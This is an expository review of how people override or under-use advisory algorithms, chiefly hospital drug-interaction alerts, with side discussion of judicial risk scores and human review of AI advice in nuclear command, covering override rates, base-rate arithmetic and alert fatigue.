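# Human under-use of advisory algorithms: alert override, judicial discretion and algorithm aversion

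## Advisory algorithms and the ways a reviewer can misuse them

An advisory algorithm is a rule, statistical model or AI system that produces a warning, score or recommendation but leaves the decision to a person. "Algorithm" here has the broad meaning that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) give it in *Algorithm Aversion*, which covers any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, whether a short checklist or a neural network. The reviewer is the person who receives the advice and decides, and an override is a decision against the advice.

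Hospital ordering software is one of the most familiar examples of an advisory algorithm. When a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin, the software checks the pair against a stored list of drug interactions and warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The doctor can cancel the order, or dismiss the warning and prescribe anyway.

In many American bail hearings, the judge sees a score from the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates risk from nine factors. The score is advisory, and the judge makes the decision. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, classes the assessment with older actuarial tools rather than machine learning. The assessment's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome,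 with the results rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring.

Military warning systems divide the work in the same way. In 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning system malfunctioned and falsely indicated an incoming American missile. Oko was only partly automated, so the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge whether the warning was real. He decided it was false. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the incident as a danger of immature automation.

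### The drift thesis

Many people doubt that this division of labour lasts. The drift thesis is the claim that systems meant only to advise come to decide in practice, because reviewers stop questioning them. Writers on nuclear command have developed it in some detail, because governments in that field rely heavily on the promise that a human decides.

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists statements in favour of human control from all five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and from India and Pakistan. In May 2026 the United States repeated that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The factsheet notes that there are no agreed guidelines on how AI tools may be used in nuclear operations, and Su and colleagues add that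 states have yet to define which specific actions must stay under human oversight. The promises are therefore clearer about the final decision than about the advice that leads up to it. In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists expects AI to be used first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools, so it will probably affect that advice first.

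In an article for the Modern War Institute, James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that people are slow to trust an algorithm, but that their trust grows as the algorithm proves reliable and then persists even when evidence emerges that it is wrong. This is called automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when other available information shows it to be wrong. Johnson adds that operators may come to obey a system that seems more intelligent, as people obey an authority. They may also make less effort, as members of a team do when someone else is monitoring the same information. In a later piece for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, he considers barriers that might keep machine prediction separate from human judgment, such as training and wargames, and expects cognitive bias, bureaucratic inertia and competition between states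 to weaken them.

A high volume of recommendations can have the same effect, even if the reviewer's trust doesn't grow. In the opinion piece *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) calls the "decision support" label dangerously misleading and describes an operator who must approve a thousand targeting recommendations in one day. That leaves less than a minute and a half for each, even if the operator works all 24 hours. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the intelligence in front of them, in which case they would not know there was any machine advice to override.

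These fears are reasonable, and later sections take up the laboratory and field evidence that people do sometimes defer to bad advice. For nuclear command, the case is still largely an extrapolation from other settings. In September 2025 Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. The experiment closest to this setting partly contradicts the fears. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military sample less susceptible to automation bias. It is, by its own account, the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and a single experiment cannot settle how a commander would behave in a real crisis. In the later *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear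 Decision-Making* (2026), Johnson himself expects flexible, probability-minded leaders and doctrine-bound ones to differ in whether they trust, question or override the same machine's advice.

### Misuse and disuse

In several of the best-studied settings, researchers have found that reviewers mostly reject algorithmic advice, whereas the drift thesis predicts that they will accept it too easily. Clinicians override most of the drug-interaction alerts they see. Judges override risk assessments at high rates, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat a human.

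In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

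Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They argued that these alarms often result from a design error, in which designers balance false alarms against missed dangers without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a hospital's software screens 2,020 orders, of which 20 are dangerous. It flags all 20, and it wrongly flags 4 percent of the 2,000 harmless ones, or 80 orders. This is a good detector by most standards. Because dangerous orders are rare, however, 80 of the 100 alerts that doctors see are wrong. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is 20 percent.

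People can both misuse and disuse the same device. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes experiments by Riley in which students classified characters as letters or numbers while correcting the drift of a marker on the screen. They could leave the classifying to an automated aid, which Riley set to be right either 50 or 90 percent of the time. Only 35 percent used it under normal conditions, and 50 percent under a high workload. When Riley repeated the work with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation throughout a period when it was failing. Whether the students' low use counts as disuse depends on how accurate the aid was, because an aid that is right half the time on a choice between two categories is no better than a coin toss, and it makes sense to leave it off.

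### Formulas against experts

Much older research gives a reason to worry about disuse. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of making a prediction from facts about a person. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over, and in the mechanical method, a formula combines them. Paul Meehl had compared the two in a 1954 book covering 20 studies, on outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas were more accurate. Robyn Dawes later gathered evidence that even simple linear models outdid experts at clinical diagnosis and at forecasting the success of graduate students. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) then pooled the research on human health and behaviour, 136 studies by Dietvorst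 and colleagues' count. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the reverse result was far less common. So the formula usually matches or beats the expert, and experts who habitually prefer their own view will, on average, lose some accuracy.

A particular override is not necessarily a mistake. Grove and Meehl compare an expert and a formula working from the same facts, but a reviewer on the job often has more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for recorded facts such as age and criminal history, and the judge's as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). *U* is private information about the case that the judge can see and the algorithm does not use, such as an expression of remorse. *ε* is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a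 defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. An override based on *U* may improve on the formula, while one caused by *ε* will tend to make things worse, and a court's records do not distinguish the two. They also point out that a tool can predict better than judges do on their own and still fail to improve decisions when judges receive it as advice.

### One override rate, two rejection rates

Whether a reviewer used the advice well in a given case depends on whether the advice was right and whether the reviewer followed it, which gives four possible outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

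| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

A reviewer should reject a high share of the wrong advice and a low share of the right advice. These two rates summarise the table. The override rate combines the two kinds of rejection, as does its complement, the rate of agreement with the advice. Raees and Papangelis found eight studies that reported agreement, and they object that it does not show whether the reliance was appropriate.

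Suppose three doctors review the hospital's 100 alerts, of which 20 are correct and 80 are wrong, and each doctor overrides 80. Reviewer A overrides exactly the 80 wrong ones. Reviewer B overrides all 20 correct ones and 60 of the wrong ones, and accepts the other 20 wrong ones. Reviewer C overrides 80 at random without reading them.

| | Correct alerts overridden (of 20) | Wrong alerts overridden (of 80) | Override rate | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected |
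|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0 | 80 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Reviewer B | 20 | 60 | 80% | 100% | 75% |
| Reviewer C | 16 | 64 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A is perfect. B under-relies by ignoring every real danger and over-relies by changing 20 prescriptions for no reason. B does worse than C, who pays no attention. A hospital that counted only overrides could not tell the three apart.

The general relation is short. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are correct, *r* the share of right advice rejected and *w* the share of wrong advice rejected. Then

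override rate = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*.

The override rate alone cannot determine *p* (the share of alerts that are correct), *r* (the share of correct alerts overridden) and *w* (the share of wrong alerts overridden). Knowing *p* helps a little. If *p* is 20 percent and the override rate is 80 percent, *w* must be at least 75 percent, but *r* can be anything from zero to 100 percent. With a more accurate algorithm, *w* can be zero at the same override rate. If 90 of 100 alerts are correct, a reviewer can override 80 of the correct ones and follow all 10 wrong ones, catching no errors.

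Finding *r* and *w* requires an independent judgment of which advice was right, based on expert assessment or later events, which is often hard to get. A finer measure also requires the reviewer's first opinion, because a doctor who agrees with a correct alert may have learned from it or may already have held the same view. Raees and Papangelis describe newer metrics that count only the cases where the advice and first opinion differed. Medical records suit these metrics because the doctor enters the order before the alert appears. A judge who reads the score before deciding leaves no record of a first opinion.

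The drift thesis is a claim about *w*, that reviewers will let wrong advice through. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) treat human review in a similar way. They warn that operators may either over-trust an AI system or distrust it entirely, and they propose tracing how false threat data could lead to a nuclear launch and assigning a probability to each safeguard on the path, including the chance that operators check the source data. A high override rate does not measure that chance. It also doesn't show how reviewers will behave later, because, on Johnson's account, deference grows as the system proves itself, and most recorded overrides concern tools that were often wrong. A falling override rate would not prove drift either. If the hospital improved its software until 95 of 100 alerts were correct, Reviewer A's override rate would drop from 80 percent to 5 percent even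 if A stayed just as vigilant.

A high override rate on its own does not refute the drift thesis or show that people are keeping the system safe, because it counts correct and mistaken rejections alike. Dismissing a false alert about ibuprofen spares a patient a needless change of drug, but dismissing a true one can cause a haemorrhage.

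## Why clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts

### The path of an alert

Drug-interaction alerts come from a stored list of drug pairs. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied alerts in the primary-care practices of Partners HealthCare, a Boston network that included two Harvard teaching hospitals. Partners had about 5,000 such rules at the time. They came from commercial databases and were approved by a Partners committee, and the network had revised the list over the years to reduce false alerts.

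When a doctor enters an order, the software checks the new drug against the patient's active medication list. Each interaction rule has a severity grade, which determines how much the alert interrupts the doctor. At Partners, a Level 1 match was life-threatening, and the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before going on. A Level 2 match was likely to cause serious injury. The alert halted the order, recommended an action such as avoiding the combination, and let the doctor cancel or override. To override, the doctor had to pick a reason from a short list: they would monitor the patient, they would adjust the dose, the patient had already tolerated the combination, no reasonable alternative existed, or "Other", which required a typed explanation. The doctor could also order a follow-up laboratory test from the same screen. A Level 3 match produced a notice that did not interrupt the doctor.

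Hospitals set up these steps differently. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, where a panel of doctors and pharmacists regraded the most serious entries of a commercial database. To override a "very severe" alert there, the doctor had to type a reason and confirm it with a password. The software checked for interacting drugs from seven days before a prescription to seven days after it, so it could raise an alert for a patient who stopped one drug on Monday and started the other on Thursday, and never took the two together.

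### How often clinicians override

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint review of 44 studies, estimated that clinicians override 79.8 percent of interaction alerts on average (95 percent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7), with rates in individual studies from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto and colleagues, 2024), estimated a rate of 90 percent, which is above that interval. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of all kinds of medication alerts and found rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent.

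Some systems have even higher override rates. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York accepted fewer than 1 percent of 326,203 interaction and allergy alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that clinicians overrode 98 percent of the 850,672 medication alerts that one records system displayed in 2023.

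Override rates vary so much that a pooled average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Part of the variation comes from the setting. One study in Poly and colleagues' review found that doctors overrode 94 percent of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57 percent on general wards. Part of it comes from the list of rules. Partners had pruned its list, and its doctors overrode 60 percent. Repeated alerts also inflate the count, because a single decision to keep a patient on two drugs can be logged as several overrides. For a typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study, nearly a third of drug alerts repeated one that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians who had overridden the first alert overrode 99.9 percent of the repeats.

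### Whether the overrides were justified

Slight and colleagues examined whether doctors' overrides at the Partners practices were appropriate. Over three years, the practices generated 24,849 alerts, and doctors accepted 40 percent of them. From the 14,966 overrides, the researchers identified the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and randomly selected eight overrides for each. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides, or 68.2 percent, to be appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure (45 cases), heart damage (26) and serotonin syndrome, a toxic excess of the signalling chemical serotonin (34).

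The sample consists of the heaviest overriders, so its 68.2 percent share of appropriate overrides does not represent the whole network. Heavy overriders probably dismiss more good alerts than their colleagues do. If so, the share across the network would be higher.

According to Poly and colleagues, other studies of interaction alerts have judged anywhere from zero to 95 percent of overrides appropriate. The studies used different criteria for what counts as appropriate. Raters within a study shared the same criteria, and where two people rated the same overrides, they agreed closely, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), so careless rating doesn't explain the range. A second Boston study, by an overlapping team, covered the same three years as Slight and colleagues and found the same 60.2 percent override rate for interaction alerts,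 so the two probably drew on the same stream of alerts. The second study rated 12 percent of the interaction overrides appropriate.

Reviewers can judge an override by the drug pair or by the patient, and the choice matters. Slight and colleagues began with the pair. Their panel classed a list of combinations as inappropriate based on published evidence, and checked the patient's chart mainly to see whether doctors had done what they promised. Pharmacists at Leuven instead reviewed the doctor's typed reason and the patient's record for 14,320 overrides of very severe alerts. They recommended a change in 453 cases, or 3.2 percent, and in the rest considered the interaction irrelevant, the override justified, or both. This strongly supports the doctors' decisions, but the service had only half a full-time post to review more than 20 of these overrides a day alongside its other checks. Pharmacists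 who see so many harmless cases may also start to approve overrides without enough scrutiny.

The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on whether a doctor's promise to act is enough. Slight and colleagues rated 338 overrides, or 68 percent, as appropriate, but found that doctors had carried out the intended action in 214 of them. Counting only those 214 as appropriate lowers the share to 43 percent.

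The researchers assessed only the overridden alerts, so none of these studies gives the share of correct alerts that doctors rejected. The Partners figures, which come from a well-tuned system, allow a rough lower bound. If the sample was typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 4,770 alerts, and they accepted 9,883. Even if every accepted alert was correct, doctors would have rejected about a third of the correct alerts they received. The share would be higher if some accepted alerts were incorrect.

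### What the recorded reasons reveal

The most common reason doctors at Partners gave for overriding an alert was that they would monitor the patient (218 of 496 overrides). A doctor who prescribes both drugs and orders the blood test has followed much of the advice, though the log still records an override. Slight and colleagues checked 121 of these promises against the charts, allowing a set period for each test, such as three weeks for the clotting test that warfarin requires. Doctors had ordered the test in time in 43 cases, or 35.5 percent.

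The least informative entries were better supported by the patients' notes. In 80 cases the doctor chose "Other" and typed nothing, but the researchers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. Doctors may also enter a specific reason as a formality, so the entry doesn't reliably show whether an override was sound.

The reasons doctors give for overriding allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham are more clearly a formality. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that 42.8 percent of overrides carried the reason "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which is meant for a different kind of alert. Doctors there told the researchers informally that they often expect the alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as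 the default option.

Free-text override reasons can be more informative when someone reads them. Half of Leuven's very severe alerts concerned two anticoagulants, and doctors usually typed "no concurrent therapy", meaning that the patient was switching from one to the other. Pharmacists checked 8,159 of these overrides and found a real overlap in 88, so the doctors were almost always accurately reporting information the alert system lacked. Such reasons help a hospital correct its alert rules, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the doctor read the alert, since someone who had not read it could enter the same reason.

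### Why most alerts are false

The main cause of high override rates is arithmetic. Let *d* be the share of orders that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous orders that the software flags (its sensitivity), and *f* the share of harmless orders that it flags by mistake. Then

positive predictive value = *s* × *d* ÷ (*s* × *d* + *f* × (1 − *d*)).

If 50 of 10,000 orders are dangerous, software with 90 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false-alarm rate will flag 45 of the dangerous orders and 995 of the 9,950 harmless ones. Of these 1,040 alerts, 45 are correct, a positive predictive value of 4.3 percent. A doctor with perfect judgment would override the other 995, or 95.7 percent, which equals the highest override rate in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review.

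More sensitive software would hardly help. Catching all 50 dangerous orders would raise the share of alerts that are correct to only 4.8 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent instead would raise it to 31 percent, because harmless orders are so numerous that they trigger nearly all the alerts.

Whether a doctor should follow every alert depends on the benefit of preventing one harm, *B*, and the burden of one needless change of prescription, *C*, which includes the doctor's time and the disadvantage to the patient of taking a second-choice drug. With the same numbers, following every alert brings a total benefit of 45 × *B* and a total burden of 995 × *C*, so it is worthwhile only if *B* is more than about 22 times *C*. In general, *B* ÷ *C* must exceed (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Swapping a painkiller to avoid a serious haemorrhage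 easily meets this threshold, but withdrawing a drug that works to avoid a mild side effect does not.

Clinicians must heed even more alerts to prevent one injury if dangerous orders only sometimes cause harm. If one in ten would have caused an injury, heeding all 1,040 alerts would prevent 4.5 injuries on average, with about 230 needless changes for each injury prevented. Real rates can be similar. An article from Pharmaceutical Press cites an American analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that triggered alerts, in which the alerts probably prevented 402 adverse drug events (injuries caused by medicines), 49 of them potentially serious. That is one event for every 695 alerted prescriptions. This rate understates what the alerts could have achieved, because it includes alerts that clinicians overrode.

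In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), two pharmacists assessed 647 alerts from Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, nearly all of which the software had graded severe. They found 535 correct in content but only 105, or 16 percent, relevant to the patient. For example, the software correctly warns that candesartan, a blood-pressure drug, and the diuretic spironolactone can together raise potassium to dangerous levels, but the warning is irrelevant to a patient whose potassium is normal. At 16 percent, heeding every alert is worthwhile only if acting on one relevant alert outweighs making about five needless changes. The hospital had switched off 12 of the software's 19 checking modules before the study.

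The Erlangen results also give reason to doubt the severity grade. The software never grades duplicate prescriptions as severe, yet these alerts were among the most likely to matter to the patient, while no allergy alert mattered. The alerts also missed many problems, as pharmacists made 158 of their 244 ward-round interventions without any help from the software.

Most of these failures occur because the rule uses too little information about the case. At Leuven, the 14-day window generated alerts for drugs that never overlapped. Another third of the very severe alerts there concerned pairs of drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a stage of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram. The rule did not use the patient's electrocardiogram, so it fired whether or not the interval was long.

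*MARD* (2026), a paper on training a small language model to predict drug interactions, argues that the root cause of overrides is the content of the alerts, because a bare warning that names no mechanism or evidence gives a doctor nothing to act on. Evidence from Leuven casts some doubt on this. The alerts there stated the possible consequences and had a button leading to the mechanism and the literature, but 76 percent of the 173 doctors surveyed had not pressed it in three months. Better explanations may help a doctor who doubts an alert, but not one who knows that the patient has already stopped the first drug.

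### Rational discounting and alert fatigue

A doctor who reads an alert, considers the patient and rejects the warning is discounting it, often correctly. With alert fatigue, doctors instead pay less attention because alerts are so frequent and so often irrelevant, and they leave true warnings unread along with false ones.

The base rate can justify the first habit much more easily than the second. Suppose that an alert takes 15 seconds to read and that reading it is enough to tell whether it is true or false. The 1,040 alerts in the example would take 4.3 hours, or less than six minutes for each dangerous order found. If each alert took two minutes, perhaps because the doctor has to look up a potassium level, each dangerous order would take 46 minutes to find. That is still worthwhile for a life-threatening interaction, although a doctor with a full waiting room may not have the time.

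An override rate doesn't show why doctors override alerts, and researchers have seldom measured anything better. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, using the number of alerts as a stand-in, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues point out that fatigue should make doctors override all kinds of alert at similar rates. But override rates varied widely by type of alert in the Boston study that rated 12 percent of interaction overrides appropriate. Doctors there may have underrated interactions in particular. If so, the remedy would be to make the danger clearer, whereas reducing the number of alerts might remove true ones.

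The Leuven figures allow a similar check because they show how often doctors overrode alerts for each drug pair and the share of those overrides after which a pharmacist advised a change.

| Drug pair at Leuven | Alerts | Doctors' override rate | Overrides where pharmacist advised a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor Xa inhibitor (an anticoagulant) with another anticoagulant | 16,859 | 92.4% | 1.1% |
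| Simvastatin or atorvastatin with a macrolide antibiotic other than azithromycin | 1,287 | 86.6% | 12.6% |
| Drug that the liver enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down, with a drug that boosts the enzyme | 342 | 92.4% | 17.8% |
| Droperidol or pimozide with a macrolide antibiotic | 228 | 43.4% | 0% |

Doctors overrode the anticoagulant alerts and the enzyme alerts at exactly the same rate, although pharmacists objected to overrides of the enzyme alerts 16 times as often. This looks like inattention. It could also be ignorance, since enzyme effects are easy to underestimate, but doctors in the survey said they most wanted to hear about interactions of this general type. They accepted more than half of the alerts in the last row, so they did not dismiss everything.

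Doctors at Birmingham showed little sign of distinguishing between alerts. Masud and colleagues counted 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, of which doctors overrode 98.9 percent. The rate was 98.5 percent where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9 percent where it was not. It also hardly changed with whether the patient had received the drug before, which one would expect to matter most. Nearly all the alerts may have been false, since 90 percent concerned a drug other than the one on the patient's allergy list, but doctors who were weighing each case would surely have produced bigger differences.

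*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a system with fewer, better-targeted alerts. It warned about painkillers such as ibuprofen only when patients had genes that make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 63 percent of 2,361 alerts. They accepted 40 percent when the patient had a history of taking these painkillers and 96 percent otherwise, which suggests that they read the warnings and discounted them more often for patients who had taken the drugs before.

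The other sign of alert fatigue is a decline in acceptance over time. Ancker and colleagues tested two possible explanations for fatigue using data from 112 primary-care clinicians. If the cause is overload, clinicians with more work and more useless alerts should accept fewer. If it is desensitisation, acceptance of a new alert should start high and fall as clinicians get used to it. Clinicians accepted less than 1 percent of drug alerts, a rate that could hardly fall further, so the main results come from 1.27 million reminders about matters such as vaccines and screening. The chance of acceptance was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of six new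 reminders. That reminder was for the flu vaccine, which patients have often already had by late in the season, and this may explain the drop.

These results fit discounting almost as well as they fit alert fatigue, though many readers take them as the best evidence for fatigue. Ancker and colleagues counted repeated alerts because repeats tend to be uninformative, so even a fully attentive clinician would accept fewer of them. They also mention probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as it proves worthwhile. Their test of desensitisation was also weak because it covered only six reminders.

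The earlier studies that Ancker and colleagues summarise give mixed evidence. Doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks, but these alerts were not safety warnings. After a hospital retired irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent. This does not show that they paid more attention to the remaining alerts, because the rate would have fallen by the same amount if the hospital had deleted half its alerts, all of them ones that pharmacists overrode anyway, and acceptances had not increased. A chart review of warfarin interactions is more informative because it looked at inappropriate overrides. The only factor it linked to them was the number of noncritical alerts on the screen at the same time.

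Poly and colleagues report that override rates for medication alerts in general have been rising. Alert fatigue could explain this, but so could hospitals adding rules that mostly fire on harmless orders. Learning can also raise the rate. Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar (2026), in *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention*, ran a randomised experiment with about 1,700 doctors in India. A control group saw no prompts, while the other doctors saw prompts about major interactions that they could ignore without a click. The doctors who saw prompts prescribed 8.6 percent fewer interacting pairs, at first by removing flagged drugs and later by avoiding the pairs from the start. Doctors who have learned to avoid a pair no longer trigger its alert, so a growing share of the remaining alerts comes from combinations they chose on purpose, and the override rate can rise even as prescribing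 gets safer.

Acceptance does not always decline. Clinicians accepted between 60 and 66 percent of the gene-based painkiller warnings each year from 2020 to 2024, while the number of these alerts grew from 232 to 612 a year.

Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) surveyed doctors at a Japanese university hospital for *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*. Of the 150 prescribers who answered, 55 percent said they sometimes dismiss alerts without examining them, and 81 percent found the number of alerts excessive. Only a quarter of the hospital's doctors replied, and they may have been the ones most annoyed by alerts. Some clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that they had stopped relying on them. These clinicians would score as unaffected on a fatigue questionnaire,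 though they may be the least likely to notice a true warning.

There is good evidence that some clinicians dismiss alerts without reading them, but weaker evidence that sheer exposure to alerts wears down their attention. Much of what is called alert fatigue could be a sensible response to bad alerts. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes, but nobody has yet validated this measure.

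### Filtering out false alerts

If false alerts are the main problem, the obvious remedy is to give the software more of the information the doctor has. Masud and colleagues estimate that Birmingham could suppress 52 to 70 percent of its allergy alerts by checking whether the patient has had the drug before. The 70 percent figure counts any earlier dose, while the 52 percent figure counts only doses given after the allergy was recorded. They based the estimate on past records, have not tested the check on live prescribing, and assume that patients who received the drug tolerated it. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, describes a prototype called HELIOT that also reads free-text notes of past reactions. Its developers reported that it was more accurate than conventional rules when tested on synthetic patients.

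Other filters, such as MedGuard, have run in real clinics. MedGuard is a machine-learning system that learns which drugs normally go with which diagnoses and flags prescriptions that do not fit. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a 2025 study, reported that MedGuard raised alerts on 2.28 percent of 438,596 prescriptions and that doctors accepted 56.55 percent of those alerts. The study had no control group. Doctors could also accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record without changing the prescription, so the acceptance rate includes corrections to records as well as safer prescribing. The mismatches MedGuard flags between drug and diagnosis are also a different error from interactions between two drugs.

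A similar system, MedAware, looks for prescriptions that are unusual for the patient. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, according to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, it generated close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. The alerts were five times as relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions. If the last figure is per alert, as seems more likely, the total number of changes fell by about nine-tenths. Having so few alerts might be well worth that drop, or the older rules might have been prompting useful changes that MedAware does not. Reviewers at two Boston medical centres found about 80 percent of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid. The existing software would have missed 68 percent of the full set, so MedAware seems to catch errors that the older software misses, as well as raising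 fewer false alerts.

Deleting alerts is easier. Takizawa and colleagues' hospital removed two types, which had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One told doctors that a drug was powerful, and prescriptions of such drugs did not jump after its removal. The other warned that the hospital's reimbursement would fall if a prescription listed seven or more drugs. Such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point, so this alert had been having some effect even though doctors disliked it. The hospital saw no resulting harm to patients, but it tracked only prescribing, so it did not learn whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully.

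The strongest test of filtering, which involved no machine learning, was a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. The software alerted doctors only to drug combinations that posed a high risk in intensive care. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that the units gave 12 percent fewer high-risk combinations. Four of the units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the 12 percent combines the effect of introducing alerts with the effect of filtering them. The figure also counts drug combinations rather than injuries to patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research up to the end of 2024, concludes that interaction software of any kind has not yet been proven to reduce injuries.

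## What happens to patients when alerts are overridden or made hard to override

### Injuries after an override

The most detailed evidence on whether overrides injure patients comes from intensive care. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides*, studied 2,448 overrides of medication alerts for adults in six intensive care units at one hospital from July 2016 to April 2017. The alerts concerned doses, allergies, drug interactions, drugs that older patients should avoid and drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. Two reviewers independently assessed the overrides and rated 81.6 percent appropriate. The researchers found 16.5 definite or potential adverse drug events after every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 after every 100 appropriate ones.

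| Reviewers' rating | Overrides | Events per 100 overrides | Events (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 1,998 | 2.74 | 55 |
| Inappropriate | 450 | 16.5 | 74 |
| All | 2,448 | 5.3 | 129 |

Less than a fifth of the overrides were inappropriate, but they accounted for somewhat over half of the events. There was one event for every six inappropriate overrides, compared with one for every 36 appropriate ones. Better judgment would not have prevented every event, since about 55 followed overrides that the reviewers judged appropriate.

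The sixfold difference is an association, and part of it may reflect how ill the patients were. An override can be inappropriate because the patient's kidneys are failing, and such patients have more adverse events whatever their doctors do. The difference remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can account only for recorded differences between patients. The overrides also came from only 712 hospital stays, so a few very ill patients could have supplied many of the events. Some of the potential events may have involved no injury. The study had no comparison group of accepted alerts, so it could not show how many events acceptance would have prevented or how many the substitute drugs would have caused.

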